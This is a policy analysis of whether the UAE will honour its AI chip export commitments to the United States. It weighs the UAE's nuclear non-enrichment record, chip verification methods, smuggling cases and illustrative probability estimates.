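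The White House has denied that the family's business interests influence Trump's decisions. The administration cited other reasons for the July upgrade: the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The long wait for chips is some evidence against a simple exchange of money for licences.

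These facts make the July upgrade weaker evidence that the UAE kept its AI promises, though they do not show that it broke any. The official reasons for the upgrade weaken that evidence further because they are mostly about military and economic ties. The Commerce Department did not report that G42 had passed an inspection.

More evidence may emerge in 2027, when Democrats will use their new majorities in Congress to run its committees. Those committees will be able to summon officials and demand the licence conditions, inspection reports and delivery figures that the Commerce Department has kept private.

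## Whether the nuclear record predicts conduct on AI

Emirati officials were citing the nuclear agreement in arguments about chips before the May 2025 AI deal. In late 2024 one of them complained to the CSIS researchers that the UAE did not belong in a restrictive export category. The official said the UAE had already worked well with the United States on nuclear power and on space, where it had agreed to supply an airlock for NASA's planned lunar station. The argument implies that a country that has handled one sensitive technology responsibly can be trusted with another.

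### Who draws the parallel

Ambassador Otaiba made this case in an opinion article for Fox News soon after President Trump's visit. He described the audits and outside checks that would protect the chips and wrote "This is nothing new", citing the "strict safeguards" of the 2009 agreement and the UAE's long use of American fighter jets and missile defences. The UAE Embassy now writes that the AI partnership "continues the UAE's track record of safeguarding sensitive US technologies like nuclear energy".

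The embassy also calls the partnership a "gold standard". The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council uses the phrase too, without mentioning the nuclear deal. The phrase has no agreed meaning in AI, so it carries the prestige of the nuclear pledge without specifying anything the UAE has given up.

Analysts outside government more often rely on other evidence. The New Lines Institute, for example, cites the UAE's export controls on sensitive goods, which it considers unique in the region. But the broader comparison between chips and nuclear material is common. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". According to The National (2025), White House adviser David Sacks said a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with the risk of diversion. Ronald Reagan made that phrase famous in nuclear arms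 talks with the Soviet Union.

Critics of the chip deals have mostly ignored the nuclear argument. Just Security attacked the July 2026 export rule over Chinese remote access and the lack of Emirati concessions, but did not discuss the 2009 agreement. The most direct objection comes from research on AI verification that is not about the UAE. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that nuclear inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, whereas inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace of a forbidden computation.

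Supporters of the parallel rarely spell out the whole argument, but it needs something like these steps:

1. The UAE made a nuclear promise that was costly to keep and that outsiders could check, and it kept it.
2. Its AI promises are similar.
3. Its motives for keeping the nuclear promise still apply.
4. It will therefore probably keep its AI promises.

### How much the nuclear promise cost

The UAE appears to have kept its nuclear promise, and inspectors had good ways of checking. But the promise may not have cost the country much, since buying enrichment abroad adds little to the price of Barakah's electricity.

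In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to scholars who had noticed that states comply with most of their treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little. They argued that states often comply because they sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. If so, a good record under an easy treaty is a poor guide to behaviour under a demanding one. The UAE's pledge fits this pattern fairly well, since the government had announced the policy a year before Washington wrote it into Article 7.

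Judging by a rough comparison with its neighbours, the UAE would probably not have built an enrichment plant by now, even without Article 7. According to the law firm Steptoe, Egypt and Turkey balked at a permanent enrichment ban and turned to Russia for their reactors, and Jordan also resisted a ban. None of the three has built an enrichment plant.

Unlike those neighbours, the UAE accepted the restriction, and it agreed to let the United States penalise it if it went back on the pledge. This shows that its leaders will limit their own freedom in order to win American trust. It is weaker evidence that they will respect a limit once it harms their interests.

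Restraint on AI has already cost the UAE money. G42 gave up expensive Chinese hardware, and Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. A G42 executive complained that compliance costs were driving customers to competitors with looser rules. The AI record covers only about three years, but it may show more about the UAE's willingness to bear costs than the first decade of the nuclear pledge does.

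This evidence also calls for caution. Microsoft and G42 both wanted export licences. The UAE embassy helped arrange the CSIS visit and sponsored the later trip behind the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025). CSIS also found it odd that China had not publicly objected to the removal of Huawei's equipment, since China had retaliated against other countries for similar decisions. The researchers wondered whether the UAE and China had reached a quiet understanding.

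### How similar the promises are

The nuclear and AI promises differ in most of the ways that affect whether a government keeps its word.

| Feature | Nuclear pledge | AI promises |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the forbidden act | High, apart from a few borderline cases | High for smuggling; low for "aligning" security rules |
| Ease of detection | Good at sites that inspectors can enter | Good for missing chips; poor for forbidden users |
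| Cost of restraint | Very low for a power producer | Higher: compliance costs and lost Chinese business |
| Gain from cheating | A route to a bomb, after years of work | Money or favour with Beijing, possibly within months |
| Who could breach | In practice, the state | Ten listed companies, smaller importers and their customers |
| Legal force | Treaty and domestic law | US export law for companies; mostly political promises by the state |
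| Published text | Complete | Summaries of the main framework; licence conditions secret |
| US leverage | Recall of American-supplied items; pressure on South Korea | Control over future chips; G42's approval lapses in April 2027 |

Detection is probably the most important difference. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated ten ways of checking on exported chips. They considered only on-site inspection both well established and highly effective, and it mainly shows where the chips are. To check how customers use chips, an auditor can compare a customer's declared use with its line of business, which they rated low for effectiveness, or examine how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer, which they rated medium. Regulators do not yet use the second method to enforce export controls.

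Even a chip count can be faked. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check that machines run, as well as read their labels.

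Newer technology could make chips easier to locate. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Nvidia is developing such a system, and in March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. These checks could show that a chip was still in Abu Dhabi, but not who was renting it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the wider point that export controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses the chips after a sale, and for what, but do not provide a way to do it.

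The number of possible offenders matters as well. Only the Emirati state could realistically build an enrichment plant, but any of ten listed companies could mishandle chips that it imported without a licence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each company has a 98 per cent chance of getting through a year without a serious lapse, and that their lapses are unrelated:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 for one year

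0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55 for three years

On those figures, there is a 45 per cent chance of at least one serious lapse within three years, even if the Emirati government keeps every promise. Eight of the ten companies are American, so the US government would share the blame for some of these lapses.

A breach of an AI commitment could also be complete much sooner than a breach of the nuclear pledge. A centrifuge programme takes years to build, which gives other governments time to find it and respond. A company can train a large AI model in a few months and then copy it anywhere, and cutting off new chips would not retrieve the copies.

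Outsiders are also less able to hold the UAE to its AI commitments. A member of Congress can cite Article 7 of the nuclear agreement, but the AI framework is unpublished, so nobody outside the two governments can cite its terms.

The AI promises have one clear advantage over the nuclear pledge, which is American leverage. G42's chief executive has spoken of building 300 to 500 gigawatts of AI infrastructure worldwide, according to Lawfare, at a time when all the world's AI data centres needed only about 21. For now, only the United States can provide the chips for that. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so G42 has to keep buying new ones. Barakah depends less on Washington, because its reactors are already built. But Washington can use its leverage only if it finds out about a breach, and Just Security argues that the July rule reduced the US government's visibility into Gulf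 data centres.

### Whether the motives persist

The UAE still relies on American arms and protection and benefits from a reputation for restraint. In some respects it has moved closer to Washington. Steptoe judges that the UAE sided decisively with the United States and Israel in the 2026 war, carrying out several airstrikes against Iran and its proxies. But Steptoe also reports that confidence in American protection has declined across the region. It says the UAE and other Gulf states are talking to Iran about ending the conflict, or at least easing their own relations with it.

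The larger difference from the nuclear case is China's role. Chinese companies want computing power that American rules deny them, whereas no foreign customer was ready to reward the UAE for enriching uranium. China is also the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion in non-oil trade in 2023 by Emirati estimates. An official at the UAE's foreign ministry told CSIS that Beijing was pressing the UAE hard to move away from the United States in strategic technology. The Chinese and Emirati air forces held a joint exercise in Xinjiang, in western China, in July 2024.

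Emirati officials describe their position in different ways. Otaiba says that the UAE is "all in on American tech" and that "We are not hedging." But in November 2024 Omran Sharaf, the assistant minister for advanced science and technology, said that the countries best able to navigate between the two powers benefit most from the opportunities. Both statements can be sincere if the UAE has chosen American AI hardware while keeping its options open elsewhere.

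UAE officials repeatedly told CSIS that they were willing to break with China in AI mainly because they believed the United States led the field. If China could supply comparable chips in large numbers, the UAE would have less reason to accept American conditions. The nuclear pledge never depended on one supplier's technical lead, because several countries could sell the UAE reactors and fuel.

### The record in numbers

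Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the burden of the nuclear pledge matters. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the UAE is either a reliable state, which keeps promises even when they become inconvenient, or an opportunist, which keeps them only when doing so serves its interests. Before looking at the nuclear record, an observer gives each possibility a 50 per cent chance.

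If the UAE keeps the pledge, the revised chance that it is reliable is:

chance that a reliable state keeps it ÷ (chance that a reliable state keeps it + chance that an opportunist keeps it)

This short form works because the observer started at even odds. Suppose first that the pledge is cheap, so a reliable state would keep it 98 per cent of the time and an opportunist 90 per cent:

0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52

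The observer has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the pledge is hard to keep, so that an opportunist would keep it only 30 per cent of the time:

0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.30) ≈ 0.77

The same good behaviour is now much stronger evidence of reliability. To turn this into a forecast about AI, suppose that a reliable state would keep a demanding AI promise 90 per cent of the time and an opportunist would do so 50 per cent of the time.

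| Evidence | Chance that the UAE is reliable | Chance that it keeps the AI promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear record ignored | 50% | 70% |
| Kept a cheap nuclear pledge | 52% | 71% |
| Kept a hard nuclear pledge | 77% | 81% |

The UAE's actual pledge was probably closer to the case in which keeping a pledge takes little sacrifice. Egypt, Turkey and Jordan refused a ban on enrichment but did not build enrichment plants, and an opportunist in the UAE's position would also have had reactors and an alliance to protect. The military value of enrichment is a reason to put the chance that an opportunist would have kept the pledge below 90 per cent. But even if that chance were only 70 per cent, the chance that the UAE is reliable would rise to just 58 per cent.

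The UAE's 17 years of compliance are weaker evidence of reliability than 17 independent decisions would be, because its reasons for not enriching in 2012 were mostly still there in 2013. Suppose a reliable state had a 98 per cent chance of complying each year and an opportunist 90 per cent. If each year were a fresh decision, 17 years of compliance would raise the chance that the UAE is reliable from 50 per cent to about 81 per cent. The later years add much less than this calculation assumes.

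If G42 has a large Chinese customer and gives up that business before the February 2027 licensing deadline, without being caught first, that one costly decision would be better evidence about the UAE's conduct on AI than another year of not enriching uranium.

### Sudan, Russia and money laundering

The UAE's conduct under other international rules gives a less flattering picture than Barakah does, although not a uniformly bad one.

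The UN Security Council has banned arms deliveries to Sudan's Darfur region since 2004. In January 2024 the UN's panel of experts on Sudan said there were credible allegations that the UAE was sending weapons through Chad to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army. The UAE denied this and said its flights carried humanitarian aid. That December, the Biden White House told Congress that the UAE had given an assurance that it was not arming the group and would not do so. A month later Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, said after a government briefing that the UAE was supplying weapons despite the assurance. The UAE has continued to deny arming the group. Sudan also accused the UAE of complicity in genocide at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling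 on the evidence.

If the allegations are true, the Sudan case is damaging because the UAE gave Washington a direct assurance about goods moving through intermediaries. Suppose, in the illustrative model, that a reliable state would face accusations this credible 20 per cent of the time and an opportunist 60 per cent. The accusations alone would then lower the chance that the UAE is reliable from 77 per cent back to 52. But the UAE may have vital interests at stake in Sudan, as it sees them, and none in renting chips to Chinese companies. It also depends on Washington far more for chips than for its Sudan policy.

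Trade with Russia raises a different concern. The UAE did not adopt Western sanctions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so trade that violated them did not necessarily break an Emirati promise. In early 2023 Elizabeth Rosenberg, a senior US Treasury official, said that Emirati companies had exported more than $18 million of goods to sanctioned Russian entities in five months of 2022. About $5 million of that was American goods under export control, including semiconductor devices. Emirati officials said the country had robust procedures for dealing with sanctioned parties. The figures show that American chips could reach a forbidden buyer through companies in the UAE, though not that the government ordered the trade. In a July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department took a more favorable view of the UAE's trade controls.

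The UAE's record on money laundering is a better precedent. In March 2022 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against illicit finance, put the country on its "grey list" for closer monitoring. The UAE agreed to an action plan, and the task force removed it from the list in February 2024 after an on-site visit. As with the nuclear pledge, an outside body had published its standard and checked the results, and meeting the standard brought a benefit the UAE wanted.

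These are only a few cases, but the UAE's record seems strongest where outsiders can see and reward what it does, and weakest where private traders or deniable shipments are involved. The AI promises bring strong rewards, but outsiders can't easily see whether the UAE is keeping them, so neither Barakah nor Sudan is a close match.

### Whether Washington keeps its side

The UAE also has to decide how far it can trust the United States. One Emirati official told CSIS that constantly changing export requirements made real cooperation nearly impossible, and said, "as a partner we need stability". Trump's late conditions on the Saudi nuclear deal reportedly shocked negotiators on both sides, according to Steptoe.

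The Saudi agreement could also test an American promise to the UAE. If the agreement takes effect and the UAE invokes the equal-terms clause, Emirati leaders will learn from the reply whether Washington keeps its written promises. If Washington refused even to discuss the equal treatment it had promised, they would have little reason to rely on its unpublished AI commitments.

Ganapathy does not expect the UAE to renegotiate immediately, but does expect it to react if Saudi Arabia uses the agreement to start enriching uranium. The UAE could openly ask for changes rather than cheat, and it has had some success with complaints before. Its officials objected to its export category in 2024, and Washington upgraded the country in July 2026, though the administration had its own reasons, including the war. Still, a government that can get a rule changed by lobbying has less reason to risk breaking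 it.

On chips, the UAE now has the better terms. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek the same status. The G42 executive who complained about the cost of the security conditions wanted Washington to apply the same requirements to companies everywhere. If Saudi Arabia obtained the status with lighter conditions, G42 would face costs that its nearest competitor avoided, and the obvious next step would be to ask for looser rules.

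### Breach, leakage or renegotiation

Whether the UAE will keep its AI promises involves several questions, and the nuclear record is much more useful for answering some than others. The estimates below are rough judgements for the period to the end of 2029.

An open breach would mean that the UAE government renounced its commitments, or that G42, with official approval, knowingly supplied a forbidden Chinese customer. The chance of this is probably below 5 per cent. The nuclear record is most useful for predicting this kind of breach, because with both the nuclear and the AI commitments, Washington could easily identify the culprit and the UAE would put a much larger relationship at risk. The estimate should rise if the United States cut off new chips, withdrew its military protection or lost its technical lead to China.

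Quiet leakage through companies is much more likely. A trader might re-export a few dozen servers, or a cloud operator might accept a customer without discovering that the customer is Chinese-owned. At least one well-documented case is more likely than not to come to light. The nuclear pledge is almost no help in judging this risk, and Dubai's history as a trading centre is a better guide. A single case would not show that the Emirati government had acted in bad faith. The government's response would be more informative, particularly whether it opened the company's records to American investigators and prosecuted those responsible.

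Renegotiation is the most likely of the three, and for G42 it is almost certain. The company must become American or reapply by April 2027, and Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of it. The two sides will therefore have to discuss its ownership and could also reopen its security conditions. On the nuclear side, the UAE could plausibly ask in private for the Saudi terms once the Saudi agreement takes effect. It is unlikely to formally seek an end to the ban unless Washington approves enrichment in Saudi Arabia.
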